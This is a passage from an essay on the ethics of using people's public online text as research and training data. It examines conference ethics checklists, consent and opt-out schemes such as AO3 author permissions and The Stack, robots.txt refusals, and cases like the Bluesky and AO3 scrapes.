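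Under their proposal, a team that contributed a dataset would have to tick one of three legal bases: the text was in the public domain and licensed for research, its creators or copyright holders had consented, or the team could justify using it without consent. The team would also have to discuss how it stored personal data, what harm might follow if a web search could identify the writers, and whether an ethics board had approved the work. A team that reused a published dataset would have less to do, but it would still have to discuss data protection problems, such as sensitive health data.

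A weakness of the list of legal bases is that authors can satisfy two of the three options with copyright permission alone. The forum team could tick the consent box by citing the members' Creative Commons licence, even though a copyright licence is not a legal basis under the GDPR and the sister granted no licence.

ARR spread these points over several questions. Four of them matter most for open text:

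| Item | What ARR asks researchers | Part of the form | What the forum team could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Did you discuss the licence or terms of the data? | Datasets, code and models | Yes, the posts are under CC BY 4.0 |
| B4 | Did you discuss how you checked for identifying information and offensive content, and how you protected people? | Datasets, code and models | Yes, we deleted the usernames |
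| D3 | Did you discuss whether and how you got consent from the people whose data you use? | Annotators and human participants | Yes, the annotators signed a form |
| D4 | Did an ethics review board approve the data collection or exempt it? | Annotators and human participants | Yes, a board exempted it |

The answers in the last column could all be true, but none of them deals with the sister. ARR's guidance is more demanding than its questions, though a team in a hurry can answer the questions and skip the guidance. Under B2, a team that uses data without consent should justify its legal basis, and ARR warns that some websites forbid inferring people's health status. Such a rule could prohibit a distress detector even if anyone may copy the posts. Under B4, if people can still be identified through a search, researchers should discuss the possible harms.

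### The question that many teams never reach

Part D of the form opens with the question, "Did you use human annotators (e.g., crowdworkers) or research with human participants?" A team that answers no doesn't have to answer or justify the items below it. A team that only reuses web text has no annotators, and it probably doesn't regard text authors as participants, especially if an ethics board has told it that the study has no human subjects. It can therefore answer no in good faith and skip the questions about consent and ethics review.

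The forum team reaches both questions only because it hires annotators. ARR's one example for D3 is about crowdworkers and whether their instructions explained how the data would be used, so the team could easily answer for the annotators and forget the member. If the team used a language model to label the posts, it would spare the annotators some upsetting work, but it would no longer reach the consent question, even though nothing would have changed for the member or the sister.

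This was probably not deliberate. In the same part of the form, ARR's guidance for D5 is to give the demographic characteristics of the people who wrote the data, so whoever drafted that guidance seems to have had text authors in mind. NeurIPS originally put its consent question under datasets, and ARR could solve most of the problem by moving D3 there too.

For now, people whose writing is used as data depend on an alert reviewer to notice that consent is missing. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* include a model review that criticises a fictional team for scraping a website's user posts and releasing them with usernames and without consent. The team had also lied to the site's moderators to reach private data. Such an easy case offers little help to a reviewer who is unsure about a forum that anyone can read.

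### What researchers answered at EMNLP 2025

EMNLP, one of the conferences that use ARR, published the checklists of the papers it accepted in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) extracted 73,922 answers from 3,214 of these checklists, 1,809 from the main track and the rest from Findings, a second tier of accepted papers. The extraction seems reliable, since a manual check of 71 papers found three errors in 2,911 items.

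B4, the question about personal information and offensive content, had the lowest share of yes answers in its part of the form and the highest share of "not applicable". Jinnath and Zhao suggest that most teams either had data that needed no anonymising or had not checked. Readers can't tell which from a "not applicable" answer. It is correct for a paper about computer-generated arithmetic problems, but not for one that uses C4, the web collection in which auditors found lists of names and phone numbers. Someone could separate the two cases by matching each answer to the datasets the paper used, but nobody seems to have done so.

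When researchers answer no, they are supposed to explain why. The main track had 2,074 such answers, of which 213 had no explanation and 721 had one of ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao put the combined share at 44.9% and call these justifications poor or in bad faith. That is fair for the empty ones, but word count is a crude measure of quality, as they acknowledge. A team could answer no to B4 and explain itself fully in ten words: "A program generated all our data, which describes no people." "This dataset is public and many other researchers have already used it without any problems" is long enough to pass as adequate, but it leaves out whether anyone looked for personal information.

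Jinnath and Zhao also found far fewer yes answers to the questions about annotators and participants than to the rest of the form. Much of this difference must come from papers that had no annotators, for which "no" or "not applicable" is the right answer. The yes rate among papers that used annotators would have been a better measure of how well researchers treat them. The overall rate also can't show how many teams reused people's text without consent, because many of those teams would never have reached the question.

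One of the paper's recommendations could make that problem worse. In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%), researchers answered no to a part's opening question but yes to an item below it. Jinnath and Zhao blame carelessness and want the form to disable the remaining items after a no. This makes sense for the part on experiments, since a team that ran none has no experimental setup to describe. But 77 of the checklists had this contradiction in part D. Some of those teams may have reused web text without hiring annotators and wanted to report that an ethics board had looked at their study. Disabling the items would prevent them from reporting this, which is another reason to put the consent question first.

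Much less is known about the yes answers. Jinnath and Zhao did not analyse the cited sections systematically, but they noticed that some authors who claimed to discuss risks pointed to a section on technical limitations. They also mention an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because careful teams write better papers, but the result still gives authors who hear of it a reason to tick yes.

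Jinnath and Zhao also rely on public availability in their own ethics statement, reasoning that the checklist dataset they released poses limited privacy risk because the papers are already public. The dataset leaves out researchers' names but includes paper titles, which make the names easy to find. Their argument is one of the better uses of premise 2, since researchers sign their papers, apparently knew that EMNLP would publish the checklists, and disclosed nothing about their health in them. Jinnath and Zhao avoided comparing individuals, but others could use the dataset to rank colleagues by how carelessly they filled in the checklist.

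### Three ethics statements from 2026

Since the checklist answers are so short, researchers' reasoning is easier to judge from the ethics statements in their papers.

Berkane and colleagues, who studied Reddit posts about young people's AI companions, are unusually frank about not getting consent. Their institution's review board approved the study, and they start from the fact that the posts are public, but they also cite the study's scale and the problem of contacting minors. The last two reasons don't depend on premise 2, and they are the kind of explanation the NeurIPS Code requires. The reason about minors is much stronger than the one about scale. Software can send 1,628 messages, but a message from a stranger about a post on suicidal thoughts could do real harm.

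The team's safeguards are weaker than its reasons. The paper contains no usernames or post identifiers, and the team paraphrased every excerpt so that nobody could find the original by searching. But the team plans to release the identifiers of all 1,628 posts, which lead back to the originals. Anyone can tell from the list alone which posts concern young people and AI companions, and some of the people who wrote them describe suicidal thoughts. Berkane and colleagues are withholding their labels but releasing the labelling instructions, and labelling every post with a language model cost them only $9.46. Anyone with the list could recreate something close to the labels for about the same price.

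Berkane and colleagues warn that others could use their method to find and target vulnerable adolescents. The list would save such a person from filtering more than three million posts. It also lets other researchers check the study, but for this material the risk seems too high to publish the list openly.

*Making Sense of Audience Change* relies on premise 2 more directly. The researchers analysed 262 public comments from Xiaohongshu about whether the platform's World Cup coverage was attracting too many men. Their institution required no formal review because they used public posts and didn't interact with anyone, and their ethics section doesn't mention consent. But they don't treat public availability as permission to republish. They kept no usernames or profile details and are withholding the original comments.

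They also translated their quotations from Chinese and lightly paraphrased them, so pasting one into a search engine is unlikely to lead to the writer. A determined reader could still translate a quotation back and look through popular threads about the World Cup. The risk is fairly low, because most of the comments concern football, recommendations and manners. The main exception is a few people who describe confronting or reporting other users and might face retaliation. Of the three studies, this one has the safeguards that best fit the risk. The drawback is that other researchers can't check the translations or the coding, which was mostly one person's work.

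The third study relies on a licence as well as public access. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had tagged a page as containing AI-generated text. Where editors had given a reason, the researchers quoted some of these reasons word for word because they were studying the wording. They never printed a username beside a quotation, and they noted that the text was already public under Wikipedia's open licence.

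The licence adds little to the researchers' case, because CC BY-SA requires credit and they deliberately left out the editors' names. They could reply that phrases such as "promotional tone" are too short for copyright, or that an exception for quotation covers them, but either argument would make the licence unnecessary. Their better argument is that Wikipedia editors work in public by design, with every change logged, and that Wikipedia's own guidance on research allows the analysis of public data without recruiting anyone. This is evidence of what the community accepts, which a licence doesn't provide.

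These safeguards are probably adequate for the editors who placed the tags. The researchers replaced usernames with scrambled codes during the analysis, but a distinctive reason for a tag may still lead readers to the tagged page, whose history names the editor. The consequences would usually be mild, since the editor had already given the reason in public. The risk is greater for the people whose writing the editors tagged, because a quotation that leads to the page can also lead to them and to an accusation that they used AI. The researchers themselves stress that such judgements are often unreliable. Like the sister, these people are third parties, and the ethics statement doesn't mention them.

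The other half of the study surveyed 74 high school and university students about what makes writing look AI-generated. Two ethics protocols covered the survey, which took about five minutes, and every student gave informed consent. The editors had explained much the same thing on Wikipedia, but nobody asked for their consent. This difference follows the usual rule that researchers need consent to interact with people but not to read their public text. It has little to do with risk or even convenience. Three of the 797 editors who had placed tags were responsible for 70% of them, so three messages would have reached the people behind most of the data.

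## Asking authors, honouring refusals, and other safeguards

A few research teams do write to the people whose text they want.

### Ninety stories with permission

Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *FICSIM*, wanted long, recent stories to test whether language models can tell how alike two works of fiction are in plot, tone or theme. They turned to Archive of Our Own (AO3), a site with more than 15 million works of fan fiction, which borrows characters or settings from existing books, films and games. AO3 already allows academics to collect information about its stories, such as their tags. The team asked each writer anyway, largely because many fan writers resent machine-learning researchers. It followed these steps:

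1. The university's ethics review board approved the process. AO3 has no private messages and its writers rarely give contact details, so the team agreed with AO3's policy staff to leave public comments on the stories it wanted.
2. Each comment introduced the researchers and linked to a post on Reddit.
3. The post explained the study and made seven promises. The team would not train models on the stories, would replace pseudonyms with numbers, and would make other researchers accept the ban on training.
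4. Writers could ask questions publicly or anonymously. Those who agreed filled in a consent form.

Writers can have a story removed at any time without giving a reason. The team has promised to monitor the removal form permanently, and it numbers each version of the dataset so that researchers can report which one they used. This is close to textbook informed consent. However, the dataset's licence lets anyone copy and share the stories if nobody trains a model on them, and it doesn't require people to delete a story whose writer has withdrawn.

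The result was 90 stories of between 10,001 and 488,772 words, from 46 fan communities. Johnson and colleagues don't report how many writers they contacted, so readers can't tell how many refused or never replied. Ninety stories are enough for a test set, but even if all were as long as the longest, they would come to about 0.01% of the filtered Common Pile.

AO3 temporarily suspended the team's account for spam because the team had posted the same introduction under every story, as its ethics protocol required. An appeal failed, even though AO3's support staff had recommended using comments to contact writers. When the suspension ended, the researchers decided not to continue, although there were still writers left to ask, and they advise others not to copy the method exactly. The study's scale was therefore limited partly by the lack of a suitable way to contact writers. A site could fix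 this by letting approved researchers message members, with an option for members to turn these messages off.

### Contributors who offer their own posts

Another way is to recruit people first and let them choose what to share. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, recruited 1,101 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. After learning how the team would use the data, participants recalled an event that had made them feel an emotion such as anger or joy, and supplied a post they had written about it that included a picture. The team collected 7,200 posts, far more than the fan-fiction study did.

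It also produced better labels. Participants reported what they had felt, and other people then tried to work it out from 1,440 of the posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual readers' agreement was 0.47 with the writers and 0.57 with each other. In about a tenth of the posts, the main emotion the writer expressed wasn't the main one they had felt. So if the health forum's annotators all mark a post "severely distressed", they may all be misreading it. The member who wrote it could say how they felt, though they might misremember.

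Asking for consent affected the sample, as critics of consent requirements would expect. Posts about disgust were hard to find, so the team recruited for longer and on looser terms. The people who supplied these posts may differ from those who supplied posts about joy. All participants were native English speakers in the UK or Ireland.

Bagdon and colleagues acknowledge that posts may describe people who never took part, and that contributors may not have foreseen how a post could identify them. They blurred faces and removed names, and they share the dataset only on request, for research. These precautions are sensible, but removing names doesn't protect people who can be identified from other details, such as being the only vet in a village.

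A team could also ask the sister, but only through the member, and she might then learn of the post from a researcher's request. If she refused, she would also be blocking the member's account of their own distress. For a dataset that republishes whole posts, I think her refusal should prevail, because she can't change the diagnosis the post reveals, while the member can offer another post. A simpler rule would be to ask contributors to choose posts that don't reveal anyone else's health information, but the dataset would then contain little about caring for a sick relative, which is a real loss.

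Asking also commits a team to respecting the answer. If a member refuses, the team can hardly quote the post anyway on the grounds that it was public, even where the law allows it. Unfortunately, this gives researchers a reason not to ask. A lack of reply is harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues included only stories whose writers had agreed, which is right when republishing whole works. In a study that reports only averages, treating every abandoned account as a refusal would remove much of an old forum's text and protect hardly anyone.

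### Opting out of The Stack

Under an opt-out, a team uses the material unless someone objects. One of the better documented opt-outs is for The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code from GitHub that the BigCode project released in October 2022. BigCode is led by the software company ServiceNow and by Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) explain in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* that many developers had chosen their licences before models could write code, so the project also gave them a way to refuse.

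According to *The Stack* (2022), a developer originally had to submit a form with a username and email address and then open a formal request to opt out. BigCode later reduced this to two clicks from a search tool called "Am I in The Stack". The owner of a repository, the folder that holds a project's code, decides for everyone who contributed to it. Anyone else can email BigCode about personal information or a wrong licence. A third party like the sister would therefore have somewhere to complain, which an open licence doesn't give her.

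After a refusal, BigCode removes the code from the next version of The Stack, and people who download the dataset must agree to replace old copies with the latest usable version. By May 2023 it had been downloaded 50,200 times, too many for anyone to check by hand. Copies of the code can also remain in other repositories, because open licences allow copying, and BigCode found these copies hard to eliminate. Models already trained on the code keep whatever they learned from it.

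Few developers objected. *SantaCoder* (2023), a report on BigCode's first model, reports nine opt-out requests by the first deadline, and 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the data for its next model, StarCoder. For the much larger second version of the dataset, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that BigCode removed 22,066 files belonging to 91 users and organisations, or about one file in 30,000.

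The low number of opt-outs is good evidence that few people will use an opt-out, but weak evidence that the rest agree. Developers with open licences may be content, since none of the 50 people in BigCode's interviews and workshops wanted to opt out. But these were mostly researchers, engineers and community managers who had come to talk about data governance. BigCode announced the opt-out largely on social media, where most GitHub users would never have seen it. Some of those who did object said they would have preferred an opt-in.

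### Refusal by robots.txt

Website operators can use a robots.txt file to refuse crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. They can refuse all crawlers or list large ones by name. The file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) recorded how quickly website operators began to refuse crawlers. They examined archived robots.txt files, dating from 2016 to April 2024, for 14,000 websites that supplied text to three training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They then estimated how much of the text came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI developer or web archive.

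| Source of the text | Blocked in 2023 | Blocked in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All sites in the three collections | About 1% | 5–7% |
| The 4,000 or so largest sites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Website operators began blocking AI crawlers more often after OpenAI and Google gave theirs names that could be blocked. Sites' terms of service were stricter than their crawler rules and restricted about 45% of C4, although most crawlers don't read them. The terms and the crawler rules often contradicted each other. Some operators also blocked names that Anthropic didn't recognise as its own but didn't block its actual crawler.

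All of this came too late to affect C4, whose pages date from April 2019. An operator who blocks crawlers today prevents future crawling but doesn't remove pages from collections that people have already downloaded.

More recent figures count websites, not text, so they can't simply extend the table. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the million most visited sites in August and September 2025. They found that 10.6% of these sites, and 25.2% of the top thousand, disallowed OpenAI's training crawler. They also sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages taken from the Common Crawl archive. More than 20% of its text from before 2024 came from sites that had since blocked Common Crawl.

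Refusals can skew a collection, just as individual consent can. Among news outlets that a ratings site judged highly factual, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those it rated low. A developer who respects refusals will therefore collect a higher proportion of unreliable news. The effect may be limited to news, since the average educational quality of newly collected pages did not fall.

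Evidence on whether crawlers obey sites' refusals is mixed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a study that found only moderate compliance among AI crawlers, partly because some programs impersonate well-known crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026) mentions a 2025 report by the internet company Cloudflare that the AI search company Perplexity had used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that blocked its official one.

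A robots.txt file also lets a site operator specify who may copy a page, but not what they may do with it. An operator who objects to commercial AI often ends up blocking archives and academics too. Longpre and colleagues found that 83% of sites that blocked any of these crawlers also blocked Common Crawl.

Newer standards try to distinguish between different uses of a page. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy, which adds a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI training and AI input. AI input roughly means giving a page to a model to help it answer a question. Cloudflare said it would add such a line to the files it manages for customers, which could spread the format quickly. Earlier attempts were not widely adopted. In 2025, fewer than 0.2% of the top million sites used a "noai" tag, and according to *terms.txt*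 most sites still rely on plain robots.txt. All of these signals, like CC signals in their original form, are requests.

### The operator's refusal and the member's

Longpre and colleagues call website administrators "imperfect proxies" for the people who hold copyright in a site's text. This is clearest on forums and social networks, where the operator's robots.txt file covers text written almost entirely by members.

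Operators and members can disagree in either direction. The health forum's operators offer the whole archive for download, and a member who objects has no way to say so in the file. Other operators might block every crawler even though some members would gladly help medical researchers. Operators also have financial interests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers, including *The Times* and *Le Monde*, blocked popular AI crawlers but let in OpenAI's under licensing deals. Some refusals are evidently an opening position in a negotiation over price, and if a forum made such a deal, its members might receive none of the money.

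A researcher should still respect the file, since ignoring it would override the only refusal on record. But a team can't infer what the members want from the lack of a file, and even when there is one, the team still has to ask them if the operator later sells access.

### After a dataset is out

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine-learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a million public posts from the social network Bluesky, labelled with who had written each one and when. Hundreds of users protested. *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, which is sympathetic to AI developers, describes death threats and accusations of theft. Van Strien removed the posts the next day and apologised for having "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection", according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face*.

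Other people then released larger copies. A week later, 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* found collections of two million, eight million and 298 million posts on Hugging Face, along with at least six more. The description of the largest included a reply to anyone who objected, "Then don't post." This is a blunt version of premise 2, that researchers may study whatever anyone may read. 404 Media suggests that the outrage attracted the copiers, some of whom were clearly trolling. If so, the protest persuaded one person but led others to put its supporters' posts in more datasets.

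Fan writers had a legal tool, the copyright takedown notice. In April 2025 a Hugging Face user called nyuuzyou released about 12.6 million works from AO3. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* describes them as "publicly available" and lists the full text, title and author of each. That is 140,000 times as many stories as Johnson and colleagues got permission for, and the release probably includes many of the stories in their study. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, a page on a fan-run wiki, says that the news broke on 15 April and that takedown notices had closed all of the user's scraped datasets by 23 April. But nyuuzyou had uploaded them again by then.

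AO3 had already tried to prevent this kind of copying. The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs the site, says in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that it asked Common Crawl not to scrape the site in December 2022, but that it can't remove stories from existing datasets. Johnson and colleagues chose stories written after that date because models were unlikely to have trained on them, an assumption that looks much less safe now.

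Withdrawn datasets can stay in use for years. DukeMTMC contained footage of people filmed without their consent in 2014 by eight cameras on Duke University's campus. It went offline in June 2019 after press coverage. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, who analysed nearly 1,000 papers citing three datasets of faces and people, found that researchers kept using copies and modified versions of it. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to working with datasets, calls such collections "zombie datasets" and cites a study that traced six of them.

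Many of these researchers may not have known about the withdrawal, because a dataset can disappear without explanation. In that study, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who withdraw a dataset publish their reasons and a timetable, let users appeal, and ask future researchers to confirm that they aren't using a withdrawn version. Conference checklists would be a natural place to ask for that confirmation. This would do nothing about trolls, but most of the researchers in the Duke case presumably wanted to publish, so a checklist could have reached them.

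### Substitutes for individual consent

Consent is meant to protect people, give them control and maintain trust, and a team that can't ask everyone can still serve some of those purposes.

Telling people after the fact helps with trust, and it gives them some control if they can still withdraw before the team publishes or trains a model. It can't protect them from anything that has already happened. In the survey of Reddit users described earlier, telling people afterwards made them slightly more accepting of a use, but asking first made a bigger difference. A notice on the forum would also be gentler than direct messages to members in distress, though it could reach the sister only if she reads the forum.

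Consulting the community works best before the design is final. Johnson and colleagues' conversations with members of fan communities led them to ban training on the dataset, which protects every writer in it. Consultation can also reveal harms that researchers wouldn't think of, and of these substitutes it is probably the best at building trust. But it gives individuals no control, and the people who attend may not be typical. BigCode found no one at its workshops who wanted to opt out, although dozens of developers did opt out. Ciston points to the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which go further by giving a community authority over data about it. A health forum seldom has a body able to exercise such authority, and a patients' committee still wouldn't represent relatives who never joined.

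Gated access, which requires researchers to apply for the data, is mainly a form of protection and suits the most dangerous material. BigCode, for example, marked personal details in 12,000 samples of code to train a program that detects them. The labelled samples are practically an index of people's secrets, so the project approves each request individually. But gating gives the power to refuse to the gatekeeper, not to the people in the data. It also makes studies harder to check and can favour applicants from well-known universities. The 2008 Facebook release was gated too, but Zimmer identified the college from documents that were not.

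An expiry date would require everyone to delete their copies after, say, five years. I haven't found a large text collection that does this. BigCode comes close, with a rule about updating copies and a plan to stop distributing The Stack in its current form if it can no longer maintain it. Expiry would protect people against better identification tools in future, and members who delete their posts would have a good chance of eventually disappearing from the data. But they would have no say over the first five years, dishonest users would ignore the date, models trained on the data would remain after it expired, and researchers couldn't rerun old studies on the same data.

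The last option is not to build the dataset. If a system would reduce complex identities to crude categories or add to imbalances of power, Ciston advises, "just don't build it." This is the only substitute that completely protects the sister from this team, though it doesn't stop anyone else from building one, as the Bluesky copies show. It follows the wishes of everyone who would have refused but goes against those of everyone who would have agreed, including members who might want a moderator to notice when they are in trouble. Not building seems right for a detector meant to help insurers set premiums. For one meant to help the forum's moderators, a team should first try a smaller dataset of posts that members volunteer.

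### Consent as an empty click

If the law required consent for every use of every post, sites would probably add a sentence to the terms that people accept when they join, and almost everyone would click without reading it. The invented forum has already done this with its Creative Commons licence, and the Chinese lymphoma forum did it with a clause about researchers. If researchers instead had to ask separately for each study, someone whose posts were in even a tenth of the Reddit studies in the review mentioned earlier would have had more than 70 requests. After the first few, they would probably click through the rest without reading them. Critics conclude that consent at this scale would protect nobody and would give companies a better excuse than they have now.

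The usual reply is that such a click was never informed consent. Ciston argues that consent has to go beyond disclosure in terms of service. On this view, the objection shows that a bad way of asking for consent fails. The fan writers received a page about one project from named researchers who answered questions, and there is no reason to think their agreement was uninformed.

Asking authors for consent can work in small studies, but not in large ones. A developer training a general model can't tell millions of people specifically what their text will be used for, because others will use the model in ways the developer can't predict. Authors could set a standing preference, such as allowing university research but refusing commercial training. That would be better than nothing, though still closer to a licence than to informed consent.

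When few people pay attention, the default decides for nearly everyone. An opt-out like The Stack's includes people who stay silent and an opt-in excludes them, so neither result reveals much about what they want. The fairest policy is probably to set the default by risk. A team could include film reviews unless someone objects and leave out accounts of illness unless someone agrees. It could send individual requests only when it wants to quote, label or republish one person's words, so that people would get few enough to read them.

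Gated datasets and bans on training rely on terms that researchers accept in order to download a file, and researchers may click without reading, just as the member did with the forum's licence. If a click is too weak to count as the member's consent, it is also a weak guarantee that the researcher will keep the promises made to the member.
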